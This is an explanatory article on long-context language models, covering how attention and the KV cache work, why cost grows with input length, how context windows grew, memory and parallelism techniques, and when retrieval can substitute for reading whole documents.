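# Long-context language models: the uses that need long inputs and the cost of attention

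## What is a context window, and what happens when a model reads a long input?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more of it, one small piece, called a token, at a time. At every step the model works from its context, which includes the user's question, any documents that came with it, the conversation so far, and whatever the model has already written in reply. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts as context. In 2019 the limit for a leading model was about a thousand tokens. In late 2026 a million is the common size, and people fill the window with whole books, software projects, recordings, and the logs of automated work that goes on for days.

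Almost all current language models use an operation called attention, which compares each token with the tokens before it. In the basic form of attention, the amount of computation grows faster than the length of the input, which causes most of the difficulty with long inputs.

### Tokens

A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, while long or rare ones break into several tokens. Google's guidance for its Gemini models is that a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. Models that accept images or audio turn those into tokens too, each representing a patch of an image or a short slice of a recording.

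The first Harry Potter book has around 75,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens, according to *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI. A window of one million tokens would hold about ten copies. By Google's range, the book would be between about 94,000 and 125,000 tokens. Tokenizers also differ between models, so a million tokens may be slightly more text in one model than in another.

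### One step of attention

When a model reads the sentence "Rivers burst their banks", it first replaces each token, assumed here to be one word, with a list of numbers. It then revises these lists in stages. The list for "banks" is ambiguous at first, since the word could mean the edges of a river or places that hold money. Attention is the step that brings information from "Rivers" into the list for "banks".

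The model multiplies each token's list by three tables of numbers, fixed during training, to get three shorter lists. The query represents the kind of information that is relevant to the token, the key represents the kind of information the token can provide, and the value is that information itself. These descriptions are loose, because training produces whatever numbers work and nobody assigns them a meaning.

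To process "banks", the model takes the query of "banks" and compares it with the key of each token so far, "banks" included. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the total is the score. Suppose the query of "banks" is (2, 1) and the key of "Rivers" is (1, 1). The score is then 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. With invented numbers for the other words as well, the whole step looks like this:

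| Token | Key | Score with the query (2, 1) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.64 | (10, 0) |
| burst | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| their | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.03 | (0, 10) |
| banks | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

The weights come from the scores. The model raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four, which makes every weight positive and the total 1. For "Rivers" that is 20.1 divided by 31.2, or 0.64. (Real models first divide the scores by a constant that depends on the length of the keys, a detail the example leaves out.)

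The model then takes a weighted sum, multiplying each value by its weight and adding the products. The first entry is 0.64 × 10 + 0.24 × 5 = 7.6, and the second, computed the same way, is 2.4. The sum, (7.6, 2.4), comes mostly from the value of "Rivers". The model multiplies it by another learned table and adds the result to the numbers it already had for "banks".

The other three words go through the same procedure. "Rivers" is compared only with its own key, "burst" with two keys and "their" with three, so the sentence takes ten comparisons in all. No token uses information from later tokens, because the model learns by predicting the next token, and seeing later tokens would reveal the answer. Comparing every token with itself and all earlier tokens in this way is called full attention.

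One set of queries, keys and values makes up a head. Each head produces only one set of weights per token, but a word can depend on several others for different reasons, so models run many heads side by side, each with its own tables. One head may come to link pronouns with nouns while another links verbs with their subjects, though many heads have no role so easy to name. The model combines the heads' outputs and passes each token's numbers through a small network that treats every token separately. These steps make up one layer. The next layer repeats them on the revised numbers with its own tables. A model with 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up all these tables) might have 80 layers and represent each token by 8,192 numbers. Stacking layers lets information travel indirectly. One layer can carry something from "Rivers" to "their", and a later layer can carry it on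 to "banks".

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Suppose a user submits the prompt "Rivers burst their banks" and the model has to continue it. The model works in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt before writing anything. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the model can process its tokens in parallel within each layer, as Sebastian Raschka explains in a guide to context length. At the end of prefill, the model uses the numbers it has computed for the last token, "banks", to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one of these tokens, say "in".

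During decode, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, with one pass through all the layers for each token. It processes "in" to get probabilities for the next token, perhaps "spring", then processes "spring" to get probabilities for the one after that. Prefill accounts for most of the pause before the user sees the first word, and decode sets the pace at which the rest follows.

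The software that runs the model stores each token's keys and values from every layer so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again on each pass. This store is called the KV cache (K for keys, V for values). The keys and values can be reused because they don't depend on later tokens, so adding "in" doesn't change those of the four words before it. To process "in", each head computes a new query, key and value, and compares the query with five keys, four from the cache and the new one. Without the cache, it would also have to repeat the ten earlier comparisons. Old queries aren't needed because the model uses a query only while processing its own token.

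As Raschka also points out, the cache saves the model from recomputing old keys and values, but in full attention each new query must still be compared with all of them. With the Harry Potter book as the prompt, that means about 100,000 comparisons per head, in every layer, for each token of the answer. The answer lengthens the history too, so each token takes slightly more computation than the one before. The cache's memory use also grows in proportion to the text it covers, which matters a great deal for long inputs.

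### The window and the length in use

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model accepts, and most requests are far shorter. As Raschka notes, a model with a maximum of 128,000 tokens that receives a request of 2,000 does the work for 2,000. Raschka also distinguishes this maximum from the length of the texts used in training and from the length over which the model can reliably find and use information for a given task. People easily confuse the three. An engineer can raise the maximum by changing a setting and adjusting how the model numbers its positions, but this alone doesn't train the model to handle longer text. How well the model works at its maximum length therefore needs separate measurement.

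According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, everything in a request counts toward the context window, including the application developer's standing instructions, all earlier messages, documents and images, descriptions of the tools the model can use, and the results those tools return. The model's output also counts, including the reasoning it writes before its answer. Because each new turn in a conversation resends the previous turns, a series of short messages can add up to a long input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for one of that company's strongest models, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may take at most 922,000 and the output at most 128,000.

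What happens at the limit depends on the application. Anthropic's service rejects a request if its input is too long, and if a recent model reaches the limit while writing, the answer stops there. Other systems drop the oldest tokens or replace them with a summary. Raschka warns against dropping them silently, since they may include an instruction or definition that everything later depends on. Even with a large window, the model can't access text outside the current request unless the application sends it again.

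Context windows can also vary by customer within the same family of models. AI Toolbox (2026), a third-party guide, reports that Google's Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576 tokens when developers call them directly, while the Gemini app limits users without a paid plan to 32,000.

### How windows grew

Early language models could process only a few tokens or a few dozen, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). This limit rose slowly across OpenAI's first GPT models. Rickard, in *The Context Length Observation*, lists 512 tokens for GPT-1 in 2018, 1,024 for GPT-2 in 2019, 2,048 for GPT-3 in 2020 and 4,096 for GPT-3.5 in 2022. GPT-4 started at 8,192 in 2023, and later versions reached 128,000.

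Other developers were moving faster by then. Epoch AI's table of window sizes lists Anthropic's Claude 2 at 100,000 tokens in July 2023, just about enough for the Harry Potter book. It lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at two million in May 2024 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout at ten million in April 2025. Many models released around the same time as Llama 4 still had windows of only 128,000 tokens.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. It collected window sizes and release dates for 123 models, the latest from June 2025, and kept those whose windows were among the ten longest when they were released. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window size against release date, calculated the growth rate from the slope, and resampled the data to get the interval.

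The estimate describes those two years fairly well, but growth then slowed. At 30-fold a year, the ten million tokens of April 2025 would have become 300 million by April 2026. Instead, the leading developers settled at about one million. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra slightly exceeds that, and Anthropic lists a million for Claude Fable 5.2 and its other recent models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of models that anyone can download, made a million tokens the default across its official services in April 2026 with DeepSeek-V4. By November, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 was describing million-token context as having gone from a selling point to standard equipment, in *千万token下，比DeepSeek式稀疏注意力再快22倍* (2026). Google had offered a million tokens in May 2024, so the record has changed less since then than the number of models that come close to it.

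Some models have larger windows. On December 2, 2026, the company Subquadratic released a model with a window of four million tokens, which it presents in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). Such windows are rare partly because they are expensive. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that took ten million tokens but, according to Epoch AI's essay, chose not to release it because it cost too much to run.

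The inputs that fill windows of this size come mainly from five sources. The first is documents, such as books, contracts, case files and collections of research papers. The second is code, since a software project can contain many thousands of files that refer to one another. The third is the histories of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent's context grows with every command it issues and every result it receives. The fourth source is images and video, and the fifth is audio, such as recorded meetings and calls.

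## Why does a longer input cost more than in proportion?

Each head needed ten comparisons for the four words of "Rivers burst their banks". A sentence of eight words needs 36. An input of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, which is about n²/2 for long inputs. Doubling the length of a long input therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The first Harry Potter book, at about 100,000 tokens, needs about five billion comparisons per head in every layer, and an input of a million tokens needs about 500 billion.

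At short lengths these comparisons are a small part of the model's work. We can calculate where they begin to dominate for the 70-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, which has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token. Each layer has 64 heads, and each head works with queries, keys and values of 128 numbers. The heads share keys and values in groups of eight, so a layer produces only eight sets of them, called key-value heads. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives these dimensions for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The model is old by now, but its dimensions are public, unlike those of the leading models of 2026, and it uses full attention in every layer, which keeps the calculation simple.

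### Counting the operations in prefill

An operation here means one multiplication or one addition. To compare a query with a key, a head multiplies 128 pairs of numbers and adds up the products, which takes 256 operations. Multiplying the matching value by its weight and adding it to the running total takes another 256. Across 64 heads that makes 32,768 operations, or 4 × 8,192, for each pair of tokens in each layer. With 80 layers and n²/2 pairs, the total is

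attention = 4 × 8,192 × 80 × n²/2 = 2 × 80 × 8,192 × n² ≈ 1.31 million × n².

(The exponentials that turn scores into weights add a little more, which the formula ignores.)

The rest of the model handles each token separately, so its work grows in proportion to n. Nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives

everything else = 2 × 70 billion × n = 1.4 × 10¹¹ × n.

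Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) apply the same two formulas to a 405-billion-parameter Meta model in *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference*. They calculate that a million-token input takes 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations for attention and 8.1 × 10¹⁷ for everything else. The calculations for the 70-billion-parameter model are below.

| Input length in tokens | Attention | Everything else | Total | Attention's share |
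|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.45 × 10¹⁸ | 90% |

Attention and the rest of the model take equal numbers of operations at about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of one Harry Potter book. The total grows almost in proportion to input length well below that point and almost with its square well above it. Going from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 multiplies the operations by 18, and going from 100,000 to a million multiplies them by 54. A million-token input therefore takes about 950 times as many operations as a 10,000-token input, with attention taking about nine times as many as everything else.

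Setting the two formulas equal and cancelling shows that the crossover length is the number of parameters divided by the product of the number of layers and the width. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers of width 4,096 and crosses over at about 61,000 tokens. The 405-billion version has 126 layers of width 16,384 and crosses over at about 196,000. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. Full attention in a model like this would take more computation than everything else at shorter lengths than the total size suggests.

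### Do measured times follow the formula?

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of operations only if arithmetic limits the hardware's speed. Arithmetic is the limit during prefill, according to *Co-Designing AI Model Attention for Fast, Interactive Long-Context Inference*, a guide from NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs (the chips that run large models). A GPU that has fetched a key from memory can use it for thousands of queries at once, so fetching takes little time compared with calculating.

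We can check the formulas above against timings in *FlashPrefill V2* (2026), a paper on faster prefill. It reports how long Llama 3.1 8B took to produce its first token with ordinary full attention at six input lengths. The last column is calculated from the formulas, using the model's dimensions.

| Input length | Time to first token | Growth over the previous row | Growth the formula predicts |
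|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.15 s | | |
| 8K | 0.29 s | 1.9× | 2.1× |
| 16K | 0.63 s | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| 32K | 1.49 s | 2.4× | 2.4× |
| 64K | 3.95 s | 2.7× | 2.7× |
| 128K | 11.81 s | 3.0× | 3.0× |

The formula is visibly off only at the shortest lengths, where fixed setup time makes up more of the total. It fits Yang and colleagues' timings for the 405-billion-parameter model nearly as well. On eight GPUs, prefill took 1.7 seconds at 8K tokens, 7.7 at 32K and 42 at 128K. These times grew by factors of 4.4 and 5.5, compared with 4.5 and 5.7 from the formula.

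Another way to test the formulas is to measure attention's share of prefill time. *SIFT* (Sanovar and Taneja, 2026) reports that in MiniMax M2.5, a mixture-of-experts model, attention took 11% of the time at 8K tokens, 47% at 64K and 63% at 127K. If the formulas hold, the ratio of attention time to all other time should grow in proportion to length. It grew about sevenfold from 8K to 64K, an eightfold increase in length, and nearly doubled from 64K to 127K. These figures imply that attention takes half the time at around 73,000 tokens. Counting operations alone would put that point at a shorter length, probably because the count leaves out the time spent choosing experts and passing data between GPUs.

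Other models spend more of their time on attention. In NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026), attention takes 91% of the prefill time in a layer of DeepSeek-R1 at 128K tokens. In *VSPrefill*, Chen (2026) found that attention took 58 seconds in a small model, Qwen3-4B, at 256K tokens, or 89.5% of the wait for the first token. The formula gives about 90% for that model, which has 36 layers and 32 heads of 128 numbers each.

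At a million tokens Chen's figure is 98.6%, against a predicted 97%, but attention took much longer than predicted. Quadrupling the length should have multiplied the time by 16, to about 15 minutes, but attention took more than an hour. Something other than the number of operations slowed that run, perhaps a shortage of memory. The formula is best treated as a minimum for how fast the time grows, since real systems can be slower when an input strains other parts of the machine.

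### FlashAttention and the table of scores

Until 2022, the memory needed for attention also grew with the square of the input's length. Standard software computed the scores for all pairs of tokens and wrote the whole table to the GPU's main memory. It then read the table back to turn the scores into weights, wrote the weights out, and read them back to combine the values. For the 70-billion model, with 64 heads and two bytes per score, the table for a single layer takes about 13 GB at 10,000 tokens and 128 TB at a million. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) calculates that the same table for an earlier Meta model with 64 heads, together with that model's KV cache, would need the memory of about 1,700 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA GPU from 2022.

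*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) showed how to get the same result without storing the table. A GPU has a large main memory and much smaller, faster memories on the chip itself. The A100 GPU used in the paper has 40 to 80 GB of main memory that delivers up to 2 TB a second. Each of its 108 processors also has 192 KB on the chip, at an estimated 19 TB a second. FlashAttention loads a small block of queries and a small block of keys and values into the fast memory, computes their scores there, adds the result to a running total, and discards the scores before moving to the next block.

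The difficulty is that a weight depends on the sum over all the scores for a query, and a block contains only some of them. FlashAttention gets round this by keeping the sum so far and rescaling. In the "Rivers burst their banks" example, the scores for "banks" were 3, 1, 0 and 2. Suppose the GPU handles the first two words as one block. It raises e to each score and gets 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 22.8, and the weighted sum of those two values is (8.8, 1.2). The block with "their" and "banks" gives a sum of 8.4 and a weighted sum of (4.4, 5.6). The two sums make 31.2 in all, so the GPU multiplies the first result by 22.8/31.2 and the second by 8.4/31.2 and adds them. The answer is (7.6, 2.4), as before. (The real algorithm also tracks the largest score, so that the exponentials don't grow too big for the number format.)

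The method's result is exact, so developers could adopt it without changing their models. On GPT-2, it ran attention up to 7.6 times faster than the standard code. In one of Dao and colleagues' training measurements, it did slightly more arithmetic than the standard method (75 billion operations compared with 67 billion) but moved much less data to and from main memory (4.4 GB compared with 40 GB). The run took 7.3 milliseconds, compared with 41.7 for the standard method.

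The extra memory that FlashAttention needs grows only in proportion to the input, but it makes as many comparisons as before. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that even the traffic to main memory still grows with the square of the length, though from a far smaller starting point. The Llama 3.1 8B times in the table above came from recent versions of FlashAttention, and they still clearly grow with length. To avoid this growth, a model has to skip comparisons, as sparse attention does.

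### How much memory the cache takes

With the score table gone, the KV cache is the main thing in memory that grows with the input. For each token, the model stores a key and a value for each of the 8 key-value heads in all 80 layers. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 16 bits, or two bytes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token.

*The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory* (2026), a guide to planning GPU memory, gives the same figure for Llama 3.1 70B, and 42.95 GB for 131,072 tokens. *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook, gives half as much per token because it assumes 8-bit numbers. At 16 bits, 10,000 tokens take 3.3 GB, the Harry Potter book takes 33 GB, and a million tokens take 328 GB. Each token takes about a third of a megabyte and represents about four characters of text.

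NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, in full production in 2026, has 288 GB of memory. The model's parameters take 140 GB at two bytes each, which leaves room for the cache of about 450,000 tokens. A million tokens need 468 GB including the parameters, which takes two GPUs. NVIDIA sells them in pairs with 576 GB in total. The remaining 108 GB is too little for a second user with an input of the same length. The same pair could instead hold the caches of more than a hundred users with 10,000 tokens each.

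Some methods now make the cache much smaller. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its model's cache at a million tokens is about 2% of the size that a model with this arrangement of heads would need.

### How long each new token takes

In decode, the GPU has to read the whole cache from main memory for each new token, even though the token has only one query per head. The arithmetic takes little time by comparison. With a million tokens in context, each new token takes about 2.8 trillion operations, which a pair of Rubin GPUs could do in about a third of a millisecond at their peak 16-bit speed.

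Reading the data takes much longer. The pair can read 38.5 TB a second, so reading 328 GB of cache takes at least 8.5 milliseconds. The GPUs also have to read the parameters for each token, which adds 3.6 milliseconds. Each token therefore takes at least 12 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 82 tokens a second. With 10,000 tokens in context, the limit is about 270 a second. Writing a 1,000-token answer after a million-token input means reading the cache 1,000 times, 328 TB in all.

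That comparison assumes one user at a time, but real services usually process many requests together. One pass over the parameters can serve all of them, but each request has its own cache. For a single request, reading the cache takes longer than reading the parameters once the context exceeds about 427,000 tokens. For eight requests together, this happens at about 53,000 tokens each. Below that point, length makes little difference to decode speed. Yang and colleagues found that their 405-billion-parameter model took 44.5 milliseconds per token with 8K tokens in context and 46.3 with 128K, because most of the time went to reading the parameters.

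Smaller models show the effect at shorter context lengths. In *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts*, Dürrmeier and Lerner (2026) timed decoding for a single user on three generations of workstation GPUs. In GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, attention took half of the running time at 8K tokens and more than 90% at several hundred thousand.

Their results also suggest that the lower bound of 12 milliseconds is optimistic, because it assumes that the GPU reads at its full advertised speed. With Qwen3-8B at long contexts, the two older GPUs came close to their advertised speeds, but the newest reached only 21% of its own. If the Rubin pair also reached only 21%, reading the million-token cache would take about 40 milliseconds instead of 8.5. Dürrmeier and Lerner attribute the problem to the software, which divides the work by head. Eight key-value heads give a large GPU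 too little to do at once, and its threads spend much of their time waiting for one another. A technique called Flash-Decoding helps by cutting the cache into segments that the GPU processes in parallel, but common software doesn't select it automatically.

Prefill and decode therefore strain different parts of a machine, and which one limits a service depends on its traffic. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, argues in *Long context* that long-context traffic uses up a GPU's memory well before its capacity for arithmetic. This fits the traffic the firm has in mind, mainly coding agents that send nearly the same text again and again, because the service can keep the cache between requests and skip most of the prefill. A service that mostly receives new documents has to run the full prefill each time.

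### Why training on long sequences is harder

A model that only reads can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, keeping just the keys and values. Training must keep every layer's output, because after the model makes its predictions, the training software works backward through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. In the 70-billion-parameter model, each layer's output is 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, so the outputs of all 80 layers take up 1,310,720 bytes per token. That is four times the size of the KV cache, or 1.3 TB for a sequence of a million tokens.

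Even this figure assumes that the software saves only each layer's final output and recomputes everything inside the layer when needed. The recomputation takes as much work as reading the sequence a second time, and the backward stage takes about as much as two more readings, so training on a long sequence takes roughly four times the computation of reading it. FlashAttention also helps here because it recomputes the scores during the backward stage instead of storing them.

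Developers can choose how long their training sequences are, and longer sequences take more computation per token. Reading a million tokens of text takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations if the text is cut into 100 pieces of 10,000 tokens, and 9.5 times as many if it is a single sequence. Since training runs use trillions of tokens, this is a strong reason to do most of the training on shorter pieces.

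### Splitting a sequence across GPUs

No single GPU can hold the layer outputs of a million-token training sequence, so engineers split the sequence across several. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023) arranges the GPUs in a ring and gives each one a block of consecutive tokens. Each GPU computes the queries, keys and values for its own block and compares its queries with its own keys. Meanwhile, it sends a copy of its keys and values to the next GPU and receives a block of them from the previous one. It then compares the same queries with the keys that have just arrived. After as many rounds as there are GPUs, every query has been compared with the keys from every block, and each GPU combines its partial results with the same kind of rescaling that FlashAttention uses.

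The GPUs lose no time to the transfers as long as each round of calculation takes longer than sending a block. For a block of c tokens in a model of width d, the calculation takes about 4dc² operations, and the keys and values take up 4dc bytes. If a GPU performs F operations a second and its link carries B bytes a second, the calculation takes longer than the transfer whenever c is greater than F/B. An A100 needs blocks of about 1,000 tokens with a fast link to its neighbor, and about 25,000 over a slower network between machines. Long sequences meet this condition easily, because the calculation grows with the square of the block length and the transfer only in proportion to it.

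With 32 A100 GPUs, Ring Attention could train a 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of about 4.1 million tokens, 32 times the 128,000 that the best earlier method could handle. The gain equals the number of GPUs. "Near-infinite" in the paper's title refers to memory, because the method doesn't reduce the computation. If the sequence length and the number of GPUs both double, each GPU goes through twice as many rounds, so the run takes twice as long and uses four times as much total GPU time.

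Yang and colleagues adapted the ring to serving a finished model and called the method context parallelism. If they simply divided the input into consecutive blocks, some GPUs would sit idle, because later tokens must be compared with more earlier tokens. They therefore cut the input into twice as many pieces as there are groups of GPUs and pair early pieces with late ones. With two groups and four pieces, one group takes the first and last pieces and the other takes the middle two, so both make the same number of comparisons. On 128 H100s in 16 machines, the 405-billion model finished prefill for a million tokens in 77 seconds. Each GPU sustained about 500 trillion operations a second, about 63% of its peak. At the same rate, the 70-billion model's 1.45 × 10¹⁸ operations would take 128 GPUs about 23 seconds, or one GPU about 48 minutes.

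Adding machines slowed decode in these tests. At 128K tokens, the time per output token rose from 46 milliseconds on one machine to 60 on two and 71 on four. Each new token requires so little calculation that communication between the machines takes more time than splitting the work saves. NVIDIA's *Helix Parallelism in TensorRT-LLM* describes a more recent approach for contexts of several million tokens. It splits the cache along the sequence for attention and divides the model's parameters differently for the rest of each layer, so the same GPUs can share the work of reading both the cache and the parameters.

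## Do long documents need long windows, or is searching them enough?

Reading a very long input with full attention takes a lot of computation. Retrieval avoids most of it by giving the model only the passages that a search finds in the documents, often a few thousand tokens in all. Whether those passages are enough depends partly on how long the documents are, and even more on what the user asks.

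### How long are real documents?

A 40-page contract with 500 words a page has 20,000 words. At four tokens for every three words, the ratio for the Harry Potter book, that is about 27,000 tokens, which any leading model of late 2026 can accept as input.

Researchers have tested larger collections. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used the manuals of a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) used the 780-page audited accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 103 long novels, and the material in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) included 609 news articles. The largest inputs were the bundles of 1,000 documents in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025).

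| Material | Tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, 40 pages | 27,000 | estimate |
| Manuals of three machines | 248,000 | count |
| One English novel | over 250,000 on average | count |
| Gujarat's annual accounts | about 420,000 | 1.68 million characters, at four per token |
| 100 research papers of 8,000 words | 1.1 million | estimate |
| 609 news articles | 1.2 million | count |
| Legal case file, 10,000 pages | 6.7 million | estimate |
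| Bundle of 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | count |

The accounts are mostly figures, which tend to break into more tokens than prose, so their true token count is probably higher. They still fit in a window of one million tokens, but the case file is too long even for Subquadratic's window of four million.

### One case file, three questions

Suppose a lawyer has a contract and 2,000 letters about a building project. Each letter is about 500 tokens, so the file comes to roughly a million tokens. The lawyer asks three questions:

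- When did the site manager approve the new roof?
- Does the owner have to pay for the new roof?
- How many of the letters complain about late payment?

The question about the date needs only one letter. The question about who pays needs two passages, the site manager's letter and a contract clause written three years earlier: "The Employer shall pay only for variations approved by the Architect." The question about complaints, whose answer we can suppose is 140, needs every letter in the file.

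Retrieval usually begins before anyone asks a question. A program cuts the file into chunks of a few hundred tokens, and here each letter can be one chunk. A small neural network called an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, its embedding. It has been trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The program stores the lists in an index.

When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a list too. The program scores that list against the one for each chunk, just as attention scores a query against a key. It then takes the chunks with the highest scores, perhaps ten of them, and puts their text in the model's context with the question. With real embeddings the lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With invented lists of two, the question about who pays might be (0.8, 0.6) and the scores might look like this:

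| Chunk | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Site manager's letter approving the new roof | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Roofer's reminder to the owner about the unpaid bill | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Letter about a delivery of roof tiles | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Contract clause on variations | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

The clause scores low because it mentions neither a roof nor an owner. If the file has a few dozen letters about the roof, they fill the ten places and the clause is not retrieved. The model is given an approval and an unpaid bill, and may well answer that the owner has to pay.

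Search works well for the question about the date, because the letter that answers it is on the same subject as the question. Ten letters total 5,000 tokens, half a percent of the file. Search can't answer the question about complaints, because ten letters contain at most ten of the 140 complaints. Asking for 140 letters would require knowing the answer in advance, and the ranking would still mix real complaints with other letters about payment.

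### What search misses in practice

In real collections, search finds at least one of the passages a question needs far more often than it finds all of them. Banerjee and colleagues split 609 articles into 6,296 chunks and searched them with questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles. The ten highest-ranked chunks contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%.

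Retrieving more chunks helps, but it also gives the model more text to read. In another test, the researchers hid facts in a million characters of text and asked questions that took an extra step of reasoning, such as which character can't eat a certain dish when the hidden fact is only that one of them is vegan. To be sure of including the needed fact, the search had to return about 202,000 characters, a fifth of the text.

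Search by embedding can also fail on simple lookups. In Gujarat's accounts, 87% of the lines are table rows, full of similar figures. The heading that gives a figure's unit is typically 13 lines above it, so splitting the accounts into chunks often separates the two. The units are lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so a figure without its heading could be misread by a factor of 100. Tamang and colleagues wrote a program that copies the headings into each chunk. This nearly solved the unit problem, but about 28% of the chunks with figures still had no heading for the year.

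With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, embedding search answered 15.7% of their 51 questions correctly, and 35.3% after they tuned it. Keyword search, which ranks chunks by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, reached 51.0%. The best-known alternative is to let an agent search. An agent that could search the raw text for exact words, list the headings and read any stretch of lines reached 58.8%, while an agent limited to embedding search reached 27.5%. Keyword search cost 2 cents a question and the text-searching agent about 6. With so few questions, the difference in accuracy between those two could easily be chance, but both clearly beat embedding search on this book. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and tested only one document, so the result applies mainly to long tables of figures.

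*Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for records of past conversations. On 116 questions, exact word search (as done by the program grep) beat embedding search for every pairing of agent software and model when the agent received the results directly. Many of the answers to these questions appear word for word in the text. Embedding search is more useful when a question and its answer use different words.

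Repeated search also helps connect facts, because one passage can supply the words for the next search. An agent that finds the site manager's letter can then search the contract for "approved" and find the clause. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports that an agent usually lists the folders, tries broad keywords, narrows them, opens the promising files, searches within those and compares them. It almost never reads a whole document.

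### Searching compared with reading everything

*Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reviews the 2024 comparisons between search and long context, which gave mixed results. A version of Llama 2 with a 4,000-token window and simple search matched a 16,000-token version that read the full document. GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window did better with whole documents than with search on several tests, though it read far more tokens. In another study, search beat full documents when the retrieved passages were put back in their original order. None of these Llama 2 and GPT-4 windows could hold even a third of the Harry Potter book.

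Newer studies use much longer texts, and in most of them reading everything gives more correct answers.

| Material | Model | One search | Repeated search | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels (Du and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| Three manuals (Hamilton and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 mini | 67.3 | | 75.9 |
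| | GPT-5.4 nano | 63.6 | | 70.4 |
| Eleven papers (Banerjee and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.6 | | 69.7 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 53.9 | | 67.1 |

*Scores out of 100. "One search" is embedding search in every row, and for the papers it is the better of two versions.*

The novels test has 1,124 questions. Du and colleagues removed every question that any of four strong models could answer without the book, so that models couldn't rely on what they remembered from training. But the one-shot search returned only three passages of 512 tokens from books that average more than 250,000 tokens, and the repeated search could make at most eight such requests. A more generous search would probably have narrowed the gap. The result for GPT-4.1 mini shows that a model that accepts a million tokens doesn't necessarily gain from them.

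Hamilton and colleagues asked two models 162 questions with reference answers that experts had checked, and another model graded the responses. On average, the two models answered 73.1% of questions correctly when given the whole text and 65.4% when using embedding search. Giving them the whole text took about 248,000 input tokens and 11.8 cents per question, compared with 8,400 tokens and 0.45 cents for search, so it cost 26 times as much. Over 100 questions, that is $11.36 more for about eight more correct answers, or roughly $1.50 each. That may be worth paying when a worker asks how to stop a robot safely, but not for a service that handles millions of routine questions.

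The 26-fold cost difference is close to a worst case for long context. The researchers sent the same manuals in the same order with every question, and the recorded costs match the full list price of every token. Prompt caching, where the service keeps the KV cache of a text between requests, would avoid most of the repeated reading. Reading everything was also faster, with a median of 2.8 seconds per answer compared with 4.0 for embedding search.

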